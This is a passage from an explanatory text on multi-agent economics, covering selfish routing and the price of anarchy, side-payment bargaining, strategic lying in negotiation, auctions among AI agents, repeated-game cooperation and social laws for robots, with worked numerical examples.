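Total time is lowest with five jobs on each server. When a sixth job switches servers, it finishes 4 minutes sooner but delays the five jobs already there by a minute each. Its owner considers only the 4 minutes saved, and so moves it even though total time rises. When the tenth job moves, its owner gains nothing and the other nine jobs each take a minute longer.

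Reaching the best total can make some jobs slower. If all ten jobs are on the second server, each takes 10 minutes, and moving five to the first server would save the remaining five 5 minutes each without slowing any job. But if nine are on the second server, each of those takes 9 minutes, and the four that would have to move to the first server would take 10. The equilibrium with a total of 91 minutes is Pareto optimal, so the group could lower the total only by making some jobs slower. If the agents took turns on the first server, five at a time, each would average 7.5 minutes, and all of them would do better in the long run.

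The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 100/75, or 4/3. The better equilibrium has a ratio of 91/75, about 1.21, but the measure uses the worst one to give an upper bound for whichever equilibrium the agents reach. For payoffs instead of costs, the ratio is the best possible total divided by the worst equilibrium's total, so a higher ratio is again worse.

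### How large can the loss be?

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed this ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou coined its name. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) applied it to traffic on networks of roads or cables. They assumed that each driver or data packet is a negligible part of the traffic and takes the quickest route available. They proved that if the delay on every link is linear, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the traffic on it, the total travel time under selfish routing is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible, whatever the network's shape or size.

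A short argument, simpler than the original proof, shows where the 4/3 comes from. Suppose a link carries traffic x at equilibrium and y in the best assignment, and its delay under traffic x is ax + b, with a and b nonnegative.

1. Freeze every delay at its equilibrium value. Equilibrium traffic is already on the quickest routes, so rerouting it as in the best assignment can't lower the total at these frozen delays. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the sum of (ax + b)y over all links.
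2. That sum equals the best total, which is the sum of (ay + b)y, plus the sum of a(x − y)y.
3. For a given x, (x − y)y is largest when y is half of x, and it is then x²/4. So the second sum is at most a quarter of the sum of ax². Since b is not negative, this is at most a quarter of the equilibrium total.

The equilibrium total is therefore at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, so it is at most 4/3 of the best total.

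The ten-job example reaches 4/3 exactly, but the theorem doesn't cover it because one job out of ten is not negligible. Each job that joins the second server adds a minute to its delay, so the first step of the proof fails. For a finite number of agents with linear delays, Piliouras and colleagues give the standard bound as 5/2.

Roughgarden and Tardos also discuss a network, discovered by Dietrich Braess, in which selfish routing makes everyone slower. One unit of traffic has a choice of two routes. Each route has a variable link, whose delay equals the traffic on it, and a fixed link, whose delay is always 1. The variable link comes first on one route and second on the other. Half the traffic takes each route, and every trip takes 1.5. Then someone builds a link with no delay between the midpoints of the routes, which lets drivers use both variable links and avoid the fixed ones. Since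 a variable link never takes longer than 1, every driver does so. Both variable links now carry all the traffic, and every trip takes 2, a third longer than before. A driver who went back to an old route would save no time, because that route would also take 1 + 1. Similarly, when a weight hangs from springs and strings, cutting a taut string can make the weight rise.

Gairing, Vetta and Zhao (2026), in *Cities at Play*, describe a much worse case, in which people choose between two neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood is most pleasant when half the population lives there, and worth almost nothing to its residents when it is empty or full. If the two are identical, people split evenly and each gets a payoff of 1. Suppose the city then improves one of them so that it is worth 1.02 when half full, 0.02 when full and slightly more than before at every other level. Residents of the other neighbourhood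 start to move in. As they do, both neighbourhoods get worse, but the improved one always remains slightly better. Everyone ends up there with a payoff of 0.02, and nobody moves back, because living alone in the other neighbourhood is worth only 0.01. The price of anarchy is about 50, and smaller improvements make it larger. Gairing and colleagues show that an equally small investment in the abandoned neighbourhood would restore the even split.

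There is also no general limit on how much worse selfish routing can be than the best assignment when delays are nonlinear. Suppose one road always takes 1 hour and another takes x¹⁰ hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. At equilibrium, all the drivers use the second road and take an hour. If about 21% of them used the first road, the average would fall to about 0.28 hours, so the equilibrium average is about 3.5 times as long as it could be. Higher powers give higher ratios. Roughgarden and Tardos still proved that selfish routing in these networks takes no more total time than the best assignment of twice as much traffic.

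Real losses are often smaller than the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports earlier evidence that the ratio is usually close to 1 in light and heavy traffic and fluctuates in between. It proves this for a broad class of networks, but also constructs one where selfish routing stays inefficient at both extremes. It cites an upper estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore. The two servers show the usual pattern. With up to five jobs, it is best to put them all on the second server, and the ratio is 1. The ratio reaches 4/3 with ten jobs, then falls to 1.14 with twenty and 1.03 with a hundred.

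### What the ratio leaves out

With a hundred jobs, however, the worst equilibrium still wastes 25 minutes, the same as with ten. The ratio falls only because the total has grown. It would also fall if each of the ten jobs had to spend 30 minutes uploading data before using either server. The owners' choices would stay the same, since the upload takes equally long either way, but the totals would rise to 400 and 375 minutes, and the price of anarchy would drop from 1.33 to 1.07.

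Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, using the example of a road that every driver must take before reaching a fork. Lengthening that road brings the ratio closer to 1, even though the drivers make the same choices at the fork. Piliouras and colleagues apply the objection to the theorems. In the game with costs of 1 and 100, the price of anarchy is 100. Adding 1,000 to every cost lowers it to about 1.1, but learning agents would behave as before.

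The bounds depend on b not being negative, which the proof above used in its last step. A machine might take 1 second for its first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it has to cool down in between. Running x tasks then takes 2x − 1 seconds. That is positive whenever there is at least one task, but b is −1, so the usual bounds don't apply. Piliouras and colleagues proved that once such costs are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two agents who have two choices each.

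The ratio is still meaningful. If it is based on real minutes, losing 25 out of 400 is proportionally less serious than losing 25 out of 100, and someone deciding whether to fix a system may well care about that. But it can't show which of two systems has agents with worse-aligned incentives.

Shilov and colleagues propose an invariant price of anarchy that measures savings instead of costs. Each agent has a reservation cost, at which it would rather not take part, and its saving is that cost minus its actual cost. The new ratio is the highest possible welfare, calculated from savings, divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. If each owner of the ten jobs would give up at 20 minutes, the savings total 100 minutes at the worst equilibrium and 125 at best, so the ratio is 1.25. With the 30-minute upload, each owner would give up at 50 minutes instead, and the ratio stays at 1.25.

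The ratio is hard to calculate because someone has to know the reservation costs. If the owners would give up at 15 minutes instead of 20, the ratio would be 1.5, and at 30 minutes it would be about 1.13. Reservation costs at least describe something real about the agents, unlike an arbitrary stretch of road, but people may have trouble stating them, and agents may have reasons to misstate them.

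One must also choose how to combine the savings, and that choice can reverse a practical recommendation. Shilov and colleagues tested a toll in a small network with two travellers, one who cares more about time and one who cares more about money and distance. Lower ratios are better.

| Welfare measured by | Ratio without a toll | Ratio with a toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of savings | 1.055 | 1.086 |
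| Product of savings | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Smallest saving | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll lowers the sum of the savings, raises their product and leaves the smallest saving unchanged. The same team then simulated 14,178 trips on a simplified map of Zurich's roads, with business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers valuing time differently. Tripling the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre made the network considerably more efficient as measured by the sum, but no toll they tried was better than having none when judged by the worst-off group.

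One technical advantage of the product is that rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change the ratio of products. As the first section explained, those utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying them all by three doesn't change the agent's preferences. In an example from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026), tripling one player's payoffs changes the usual ratio from 3/2 to 13/8, though the equilibrium is the same. The ratio of products stays at 9/4, because tripling one factor triples every product. If all payoffs are in minutes or money, the problem doesn't arise, and the sum remains a reasonable choice.

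All of these versions assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues found that this can make the measure too pessimistic or too optimistic. It can be too pessimistic because the equilibria behind the 5/2 bound are unstable, and learning agents move away from them. It can be too optimistic because agents may never reach an equilibrium. For example, if two identical roads each have a delay equal to their traffic and everyone starts on one, they all switch to the empty road, and then all switch back. Every trip takes 1, twice the 1/2 that an even split would give, while the ratio at equilibrium is 4/3. Piliouras and colleagues proved that standard learning rules can produce losses of this size when agents react strongly to the delays they experience. Jensen and Lesser had listed such cycling among their pathologies, with arms races as the main example.

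### Shared servers of unequal speed

*On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) analyses a more realistic version of the two-server problem. Each user has a steady stream of jobs to divide among servers of different speeds. Jobs arrive at random and queue, so the average delay at a server is 1 divided by its spare capacity. This delay rises steeply as the server nears full capacity.

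Selfish users provably put at least as much of the total load on the fastest servers as the best allocation would, and never use more servers. In one example, a fast server can handle 8.5 jobs per second and a slow one 0.6 (taking seconds as the unit), and two users each send 3.25 jobs per second. Both send everything to the fast server. Sending it slightly more work would add 2.125 seconds of total delay per extra job, but the user who sends the work bears only 1.3125 seconds of this. On the empty slow server, the delay would be 1.67 seconds per job. Moving a little work to the slow server would therefore reduce the total delay, but neither user gains by doing so.

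In this example, selfish use is only 0.396% worse than the optimum, because the best allocation sends less than 1% of the work to the slow server. When each user sends 4 jobs per second, both servers are in use and the loss is 0.335%.

Kishor and Niyogi also proved that the price of anarchy has no upper limit across systems of this kind. Their proof uses one fast server and a growing number of very slow ones, with many small users and almost no spare capacity. With 99 slow servers, each a ten-thousandth as fast as the main one, their formulas give an average of about 20,100 jobs waiting or running at equilibrium, against about 690 under the best allocation. Small users move until every server has the same delay, and hence the same spare capacity. The best allocation leaves the fast server about a hundred times as much spare capacity as each slow one, because a long queue there holds up nearly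 all the work. The examples and the proof suggest that unequal speeds alone do little harm, and that the harm becomes serious when a system with many independent users is nearly full.

Kishor and Niyogi propose a penalty that makes users give more weight to delays on faster servers. When all users send the same amount of work, the penalty correctly shifts load towards the slower servers. It doesn't necessarily lower the total cost, because a large penalty can shift too much load. Kishor and Niyogi could guarantee an improvement only when the new loads lie on a straight line between the old equilibrium and the best allocation, and a designer can't check this without already knowing the best allocation.

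## When do bargaining and payments serve the whole group?

The agents in the congestion examples could only choose a server or a road. Suppose the owners of the ten jobs, who each care only about their own job, can also make agreements and pay one another. Nine jobs are on the second server and one is on the first. If four of the nine move to the first server, each takes 10 minutes instead of 9, while the five that stay take 5 minutes instead of 9. The four that move lose 4 minutes in total, and the five that stay gain 20. If the owners of those five each pay the equivalent of 2 minutes, and the owners of the four split the money equally, each payer comes out 2 minutes ahead and each recipient comes out 1.5 minutes ahead. The total time for all ten jobs falls from 91 minutes to 75, the lowest possible.

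This is the strongest case for self-interested agents. Any value a group loses through bad choices is profit its members could share, so selfish agents that can bargain have a reason to look for it. Nobody has to work out the best allocation in advance, as a designer would to be sure that Kishor and Niyogi's penalty helps. But the bargain works only if something enforces it, because an agent that has been paid to move could return to the second server and finish in 6 minutes instead of 10.

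### Binding offers

Rosenschein and Genesereth, who had argued against assuming that agents are benevolent, gave selfish agents a way to make binding deals. Each agent simultaneously chooses a move and an offer group, which is the set of outcomes it is willing to accept. An agent that accepts one payoff must also accept any higher one. If an outcome is in every agent's offer group, it becomes the deal, and all the agents must carry out their parts. If there are several such outcomes, a fair arbiter picks one. If there are none, the agents make the moves they chose.

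In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a self-interested agent can reason as follows:

1. It offers the outcome in which it defects and its partner cooperates, which is worth 5. Offering its best outcome is always safe, because it loses nothing if the partner doesn't match the offer.
2. It leaves out the outcome in which it cooperates alone, which is worth 0, because it can get at least 1 by defecting without a deal.
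3. It leaves out mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is better for both agents.
4. It expects its partner to reason the same way and so to refuse to cooperate alone. Its first offer will therefore find no match, and if it offers nothing else, both agents will defect and get 1. By also offering mutual cooperation, it can get 3.

Mutual cooperation is then the only outcome in both offer groups. Both agents have to cooperate, and each gets 3.

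Bargaining works here mainly because agreements are enforced, but each agent must also know that the other makes rational offers and doesn't adjust them in response to the offers it receives. Rosenschein and Genesereth describe a perverse opponent that agrees to an agent's best outcome only if the agent also offers some outcomes that are bad for itself, and otherwise agrees to nothing. Against that opponent, leaving out the bad outcomes would be a mistake.

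Even with enforcement, agents can again face a dilemma when choosing which outcomes to offer. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's version of Chicken, each agent gets 3 if both give way, and if only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 5. If both agents offer all three of these outcomes, the arbiter picks one at random, and each agent gets 3.33 on average. But an agent that expects its partner to accept all three does better by offering only the outcome that brings it 5. If both do this, their offers don't overlap and there is no deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth's remedy was to allow package offers, such as a coin toss between two outcomes, which the other agent has to match exactly.

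### Side payments and the highest total

A much more general result holds when agents can pay each other. Tuomas Sandholm proved it in 1998 for agents that reallocate tasks, and Endriss and colleagues developed it for agents that trade indivisible items. Each agent puts a value on the set of items it holds. A deal moves items between agents and may include side payments, which add up to zero across the group. A self-interested agent accepts a deal if it pays less than the value it gains from the items, or receives more than the value it loses.

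Payments can make every party to a deal better off exactly when the deal raises the total payoff. If every party gains after payments, the gains add up to more than zero, and since the payments cancel out, the items must be worth more in total than before. Conversely, if the total rises, the agents can set the payments to split the increase equally. For example, if an item is worth 4 to its owner and 7 to another agent, a sale raises the total by 3, and at a price of 5.5 each agent gains 1.5.

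Any sequence of such deals therefore ends at the highest possible total. It must end because there are only finitely many ways to divide the items and each deal raises the total. It can't end below the maximum because one large deal that moves every item to its best place would still raise the total, so some set of payments would make that deal acceptable to everyone. The agents can therefore make profitable deals in any order and still be able to reach the best allocation. If they run out of time, the total is still higher than when they started.

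The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that an agent's payoff depends only on the items it holds, so a deal can't hurt outsiders. When there are externalities, everyone affected has to take part in the deal. In the example of the full processor, the ten agents would together lose about 9.1 units if an eleventh joined, while the eleventh would gain 7.1, so they could profitably pay it 8 to stay away. But that payment might attract a twelfth agent that has no interest in using the processor.

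Endriss and colleagues also point out that the agents need enough money. If the agent that values the item at 7 has only 3 to spend, the item stays with the agent that values it at 4.

The theorem also guarantees little about how the agents share the total. In an example with three agents and two items, the total is highest, at 17, only when one agent has both items and the others have nothing. If that agent starts with both items, nobody trades or gets paid. To reach the best egalitarian outcome, Endriss and colleagues use agents that accept any deal that improves things for the worst-off participant, even if they lose by accepting it. Self-interested agents would refuse many of those deals.

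### Deals that need many agents

The large deal in the proof may involve every agent and every item at once. Suppose agents A, B and C hold items a, b and c respectively, and each can use only one item. Each agent values its own item at 1, the next agent's item at 2 (b for A, c for B and a for C), and the remaining item at 0.

| Deal | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
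| No deal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A and B swap | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B and C swap | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| C and A swap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All three exchange | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In each swap, one agent gains 1 and the other loses 1, so no payment can leave both better off. The same is true of selling an item, because the seller loses 1 and the buyer gains at most 1. If only two agents can trade at a time, the total payoff stays at 3. A three-way exchange doubles everyone's payoff without any payments.

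The agents are stuck partly because they don't look ahead. If B gave b to A in exchange for the useless item a, it could then swap a for c with C, and all three would have what they wanted. Endriss and colleagues call the theorem's agents myopic because they judge each deal only by its immediate effect. A more speculative agent might accept the first swap, but it would risk being left with a if C refused to trade.

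Any limit on the size of deals can keep the group from reaching the highest total. Endriss and colleagues proved that for almost any deal, however many agents and items it involves, there are values and a starting allocation for which the group can't reach that total without that exact deal. The only exceptions are deals that split into separate deals between separate groups of agents. The proof works by choosing values so that only one allocation has a higher total than the starting one, which means the agents have to reach it in a single deal. The result holds even if extra items never make an agent worse off, or if agents only divide sets of items into good and bad ones.

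Finding the right deal can be very hard in practice. Ten agents can divide twenty tasks in 10²⁰ ways, and the usual Contract Net deal, which passes one task from one agent to another, lets them explore very few of these.

One-item deals are enough to reach the highest total value when a set of items is worth the sum of its items' separate values. The total is then highest when each item belongs to the agent that values it most, and an item held by any other agent can always be sold at a profit. If A, B and C could use several items at once, C would buy a from A for 1.5, A would buy b from B, and B would buy c from C. These three one-item sales would bring the total to 6.

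Endriss and colleagues cite an extension for items that are worth more together, such as a left and a right shoe. If these combinations occur only within fixed groups of at most k items, deals involving at most k items are enough. A designer who knows which items belong together can therefore keep the deals fairly small.

### Without money

If agents can't pay one another, many deals that would raise the group's total value are impossible. An owner who values an item at 4 won't give it to an agent that values it at 7, so the total remains 4.

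Endriss and colleagues showed that the agents can still reach a Pareto optimal allocation if they accept every deal in which somebody gains and nobody loses. This requires slightly more goodwill than strict self-interest, because an agent must sometimes give away an item it has no use for. With money, a tiny payment would persuade it. Deals of almost any size may again be necessary.

Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee, since it allows the owner to keep the item indefinitely. But when each item is worth 1 to an agent that needs it and 0 to one that doesn't, and these values add up, giving away items one at a time leads to the highest total value even without money. An agent that doesn't need an item loses nothing by giving it to one that does.

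### Lying about tasks

So far, every agent has known which deals would benefit the others. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) studied agents that redistribute tasks but can lie about which tasks they have. An outside authority enforces the deals, so the agents can't break them. The agents choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, following John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem.

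For example, two delivery agents start from a post office on a circular road 8 units long. Each wants to travel as little as possible, including the trip back. The first has letters for two addresses and the second has a letter for one. Either would have to travel 8 units to deliver its own letters, but a single trip around the circle could deliver everything. If both tell the truth, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip, and each expects to travel 4 units.

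Suppose the first agent hides a letter for a nearby address, so that its remaining work appears to take only 6 units. It can now refuse to make the full trip, since that would seem to leave it worse off than working alone. The second agent must then deliver all the declared letters, which takes 8 units, while the first secretly delivers the hidden letter, which takes 2. The lie saves the first agent 2 units on average but raises the group's total from 8 to 10.

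Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that this lie no longer benefits the liar if the agents use an all-or-nothing deal, in which a weighted coin toss decides which agent does all the declared work. If the first agent makes the trip with probability p, its apparent gain is 6 − 8p and the second agent's gain is 8p. The product of these gains is largest when p is 3/8. The liar then has a 3/8 chance of making the full trip, which also takes it past the hidden address. Otherwise, it spends 2 units delivering the hidden letter. Its expected cost is 4.25 units, slightly more than the 4 it would expect if it were honest.

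An agent can also invent a letter. If it can't produce the letter when the coin assigns the work to its partner, a large enough penalty will discourage the lie. A decoy, an invented letter that the agent can quickly write for real if someone asks for it, is harder to deal with. On some road maps, an agent can gain from a decoy even under all-or-nothing deals, by making it seem that taking over its partner's route would require much more travel.

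Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that an agent gains nothing from any of these lies under all-or-nothing deals if costs are concave, meaning that adding a task to a larger set never costs more than adding it to a smaller set within it. Database queries and faxes meet this condition in their examples, but deliveries generally do so only when the roads have no loops. The designer can therefore make honesty each agent's best strategy by choosing the right kind of deal, but only for some kinds of work.

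The problems are harder when one agent's actions can obstruct another's. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine a couple who share a car and work in different places. Each would drive if alone, but together one must make a detour or take a taxi, so they can be worse off coordinating than if each had the car to themselves. Agents may also know one another's goals without knowing how much those goals matter. Two drivers at a junction can tell from their lanes where each wants to go, but not how urgent either trip is. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared a strict and a tolerant way of handling agents' declarations of how much their goals are worth to them, and found the strict one more stable but the tolerant one more efficient.

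### Rules that make honesty pay

Payments can also give agents a reason to reveal what something is worth to them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does. Suppose an item is worth 7 to an agent. If it bids 8, it might beat a bid of 7.5 and pay 0.5 more than the item is worth to it. If it bids 6, it might lose to a bid of 6.5 and miss a gain of 0.5. It can't do better than bid 7, whatever the others do.

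The Clarke tax applies the same idea to group decisions. Each agent reports how much it values each option, and the group picks the option with the highest total. Any agent whose report changed the decision pays a tax equal to the others' net loss. Charging drivers for the delay they cause follows a similar principle. Suppose one agent prefers plan P to plan Q by 10, while two others prefer Q by 6 and 3. The group chooses P, and the first agent pays a tax of 9. If it had exaggerated its preference, it would still have paid 9. If the second agent had claimed to prefer Q by 8, the group would have chosen Q, but that agent would have paid 7 for a plan worth only 6 more to it.

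The tax has to leave the group, because if the other two agents received it, they would have a reason to exaggerate their losses in order to raise it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe this as the price of stability. In this example, P is worth only 1 more in total than Q, but the group loses 9 in tax, so it would have been better off choosing Q without asking anyone.

One payment rule gives a buyer and a seller reason to report honestly what an item is worth to them, but it needs money from outside. The buyer pays the value the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports, so neither sets its own price. If the item is worth 4 to the seller and 7 to the buyer, the buyer pays 4, the seller receives 7, and someone else has to supply the missing 3.

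In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both sides' values are private and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no bargaining procedure can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens, satisfy the participation condition and do without outside money. The result covers haggling too, because of the revelation principle. Whatever agents can achieve through a complicated procedure, they could also achieve under a rule that asks for their values and gives them a reason to answer honestly. Showing that no rule of this kind meets all three requirements therefore rules out every other procedure as well.

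An example shows how much the agents might lose. Suppose each agent's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both agents name a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the buyer names two-thirds of its value plus 1/12, and the seller names two-thirds of its value plus 1/4. A seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, and they don't trade. They trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. On average they get 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain.

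Endriss and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to cases in which such tactics don't stop agents from making mutually beneficial deals. Agents in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's concave domains have less to hide, because the cost of any set of tasks is public and only the lists of tasks are private.

### Auctions between AI agents

The shortfall in the two-agent trade arises because the seller also has a private value. A platform that assigns a user's request to one of several AI agents may not care which agent gets it, so it can run a second-price auction without outside money. But the bidders have to trust the platform to report the second price truthfully, and these auctions are vulnerable to collusion. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a simpler rule, under which the highest bidder pays its own bid.

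Each agent's value for a request is the reward it expects for its answer, minus the cost of producing it. An agent would make no profit by bidding its full value, so it bids less. As a result, the request can go to an agent that values it less. If one agent values a request at 7 and bids 4, while another values it at 5 and bids 4.5, the second wins. Total welfare is then 5 instead of 7. The payment doesn't change this total because it only moves money from the winner to the platform.

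An older result, which Trivedi and colleagues credit to Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos among others, guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible welfare on average at any equilibrium, or about 63%. (As a price of anarchy in the form used earlier, this is about 1.58.) It holds for any number of bidders, even if their values are correlated, provided that they never bid more than their values. The argument is short:

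1. Suppose the agent with the highest value, v, chose its bid at random between 0 and 0.63v, with probability density 1/(v − b) at each bid b. Let p be the highest rival bid. A winning bid of b earns v − b, which exactly cancels the density, so the expected profit is the length of the winning range, at least 0.63v − p.
2. At equilibrium no agent can gain by changing its strategy, so its actual expected profit is at least as high. The agent may not know that its value is the highest, but the random bid is always below its value and can't lose money, so the bound still holds on average.
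3. The platform receives the winning bid, which is at least p. Adding this to the bidders' profits gives a total of at least 0.63v.

The 63% guarantee holds however strong or weak the competition is. Trivedi and colleagues proved a better one for markets in which at least two agents always value the request at some fraction α of the average highest value. The guaranteed share is then (1 − 1/e) + α/e, or about 82% when α is one half, because a strong agent with a close rival can't safely bid very low. The guarantee improves less when rivals are only usually close. If the threshold is 90% of the average highest value and the competition falls short of it on a tenth of requests, two such agents give no improvement on 63%, but four raise the guarantee to 74% and sixteen to 84%.

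The guarantee also improves, to about 86.5%, if the agents' values are independent. Answers from different models tend to be good or bad together because some requests are harder than others, but Trivedi and colleagues showed that the higher guarantee still holds approximately if the values are nearly independent once everyone has seen the request.

They then simulated auctions using more than 30,000 prompts and the recorded answers of 110 language models. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost that rose with its size. Each bidder knew its own value and the type of prompt, but only the distribution of its rivals' values.

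| How the platform assigns prompts | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% |
| Always to the best single model | 78.1% |
| To the best model for each type of prompt | 89.4% |
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% |
| First-price auction, deliberately bad equilibrium | 98.8% |

The auction does better than the fixed rules because each model can bid high on the prompts it predicts it will answer well. The new theorem gave a better bound for this market, but the 79.9% it guaranteed was still well below the actual result.

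Competition matters more in small markets. When one strong general model faced three weak specialists, the winner bid 29.1% below its value on average, and the group lost 5.1% of the best possible welfare at an equilibrium chosen to be bad. Replacing one specialist with a second strong model reduced the loss to 0.8%. A platform could also enter its own model and bid that model's announced value, which would set a minimum price for each request.

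These results make a good case for selfish bidding where many capable models compete. But they apply to bidders that have reached an approximate equilibrium, which learning agents may never do. Trivedi and colleagues also assume that the reward reflects the quality of the answer and that the winner gets nothing else from the request. An agent that earned money from an advertisement in its answer could outbid an agent with a better answer, and the auction would select it as if its bid reflected the answer's value.

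## Can rules and repeated dealings make cooperation pay?

The deals in the previous section needed an outside authority to enforce them. But agents that share a server today may need it again tomorrow, and an agent can remember being cheated. Self-interested agents may then have a reason to cooperate even without enforcement.

### How much the next round has to count

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section repeatedly. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both agents use a strategy called grim trigger, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. This may be because an agent cares less about later payoffs, or because another round takes place only with probability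 δ.

- Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now is worth 5 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2, which means the next round must count for at least half as much as the present one. Defecting gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so for cooperation to be at least as good, the later rounds together must count for at least as much as the present one. At δ = 1/2 they count for exactly as much, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

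Under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good, and the punishment hurts the victim as much as the culprit. Both would gain by starting afresh, and an agent that expects a fresh start has little to fear from defecting. Tit-for-tat, which did well in Axelrod's computer tournaments, is milder. It cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. But it requires more patient agents, because an agent can defect against it every other round and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, that is unprofitable only if δ is at least 2/3.

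Repetition no longer sustains cooperation if both agents know which round is the last. If that is the tenth round, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it, so both will. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of getting language models to cooperate, therefore used a random draw after each round to decide whether to play another. The chance of continuing was 80%, well above the minimum needed to sustain cooperation in its games.

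Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one agent always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too, so permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are. Other equilibria are lopsided. In one, the first agent always cooperates, the second defects every other round, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection. The first agent averages 1.5 per round and the second averages 4. Both get more than the 1 they would get from permanent defection, so neither will break the pattern if they are patient enough.

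The folk theorem is the general result that patient agents who know enough about each other's past behavior can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself. Binmore's claim that only equilibria last therefore rules out very little when agents meet repeatedly.

### Favours between delivery agents

Sen (1996) objected in *Reciprocity* that favours rarely look like a prisoner's dilemma, because usually one agent bears the burden and the other benefits. Favours also differ in size. If A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs and then asks for a two-hour lift to the airport, B would agree under tit-for-tat. But if agents only returned past favours, nobody would do the first one.

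Sen's agents keep a balance for every other agent: what that agent's help has saved them, minus what helping it has cost them. An agent agrees to a request with probability

1 / (1 + exp((C − 0.5A − B) / 0.75))

where C is the extra cost of helping, A is the average cost of the agent's own tasks and B is its balance with the agent that is asking. The numbers 0.5 and 0.75 are settings that make agents more or less willing to help.

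Sen tested the rule on agents that deliver packets from a depot along four roads, to addresses at distances of up to 3. A delivery costs twice the distance. An agent may ask another that is about to take the same road to carry its packet too, if this would save the asker more than it costs the helper. If both packets are going to distance 3, the helper's cost rises by 3 and the asker saves 6. With A set to 4, the cost of a trip to distance 2, a helper with no history with the asker agrees 21% of the time. If helping the asker has already cost it 3 and it has received nothing back, the chance drops to about 0.5%. If the asker once saved it 6, it is almost certain to agree.

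| Type of agent | Asks for help? | Gives help? |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary | No | No |
| Selfish | Yes | Never |
| Reciprocating | Yes | According to the formula |
| Always helpful | Yes | Always |

A self-interested owner would want to install whichever of these programs had the lowest costs. With 500 deliveries per agent, groups of always-helpful agents had costs about a third lower than groups of solitary ones. Reciprocating agents did almost as well, since they soon helped each other nearly every time.

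Sen then mixed selfish agents into groups of 100. With 500 deliveries each, selfish agents did better than solitary ones but worse than reciprocating ones. With few deliveries and 25 selfish agents, the selfish agents came out ahead. Sen's reciprocating agents don't share their records, so a selfish agent can exploit each of them in turn. It stops gaining when it has no one left to exploit, while reciprocating agents keep saving with every delivery.

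Tit-for-tat agents had slightly lower costs than reciprocating ones, by less than 5%, but shared the work much less evenly. Sen doubted that such a group would last in real life, because some members work while others benefit.

These results support using reciprocity against crude exploiters, but Sen didn't test an agent that repays just enough to keep receiving help. The experiments also assume that agents can recognise one another and agree on how much effort a favour took, though a self-interested agent would have a reason to exaggerate its own effort.

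### Rules of the road

Designers can also prevent conflicts by restricting what agents may do. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a Stanford project to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by different people. Requests could overwhelm a central controller, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little done. If every robot keeps to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a rule a social law. It forbids agents some actions, and in return lets each agent rely on the others not to take them.

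A law can easily be too strict. Shoham and Tennenholtz imagined robots on an n-by-n grid. If all of them follow one winding loop through every square, they never collide, but a trip to a nearby square can take about n² steps, or about a million on a grid 1,000 squares wide.

If robots can see the squares next to them, a better law lays a network of one-way lanes over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and adds special rules for the blocks between lanes. If the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n, a trip that would take a lone robot n steps takes about 3n on a large grid. The robots use hardly any extra energy, because they can switch off while waiting. With more robots, up to nearly n, a more restrictive law still gets each one to its destination within 4n steps.

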